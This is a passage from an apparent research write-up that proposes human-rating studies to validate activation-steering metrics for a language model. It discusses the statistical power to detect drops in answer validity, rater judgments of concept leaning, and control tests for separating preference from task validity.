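To validate the task-utility log-odds, researchers could collect 100 answers from the model at each steering strength and ask people who do not know the strength whether each answer is valid. The human log-odds of validity would be much higher than the measured ones, because people would accept answers outside the pair, so it is more useful to compare how much each changes with steering. If the human log-odds fell by 1.42, as the task-utility log-odds do in the numerical example, the share of valid answers would drop from 90% to about 69%. With 100 independent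 answers at each strength, that fall in log-odds would be 3.6 times its standard error, so the study could detect it.

Raters could then mark whether each valid answer shows the concept, its opposite or neither. The logarithm of the ratio of concept answers to opposite answers would give a human estimate of the leaning. Several raters would need to judge each answer, because people may disagree about what counts as power-seeking or enthusiastic.

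Raters should find both answers in a pair equally valid, and the results should stay similar when different people write the pairs. If one pair shows a large loss of task utility and another shows none at the same steering strength, the measure reflects the wording more than the model's competence.

Whether preference and task validity are separate could be tested with changes that should affect only one of them. Adding random noise to the activations should make more answers invalid without favouring praise or criticism. Asking for an enthusiastic review in the prompt should shift answers towards praise without making more of them invalid. If human ratings confirmed this pattern but the two log-odds did not follow it, the factorisation would have failed.

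Even a successful test would not show whether people like the steered answers, since a model's probability of writing a text does not measure human preference for it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to compare steered answers with unsteered ones.
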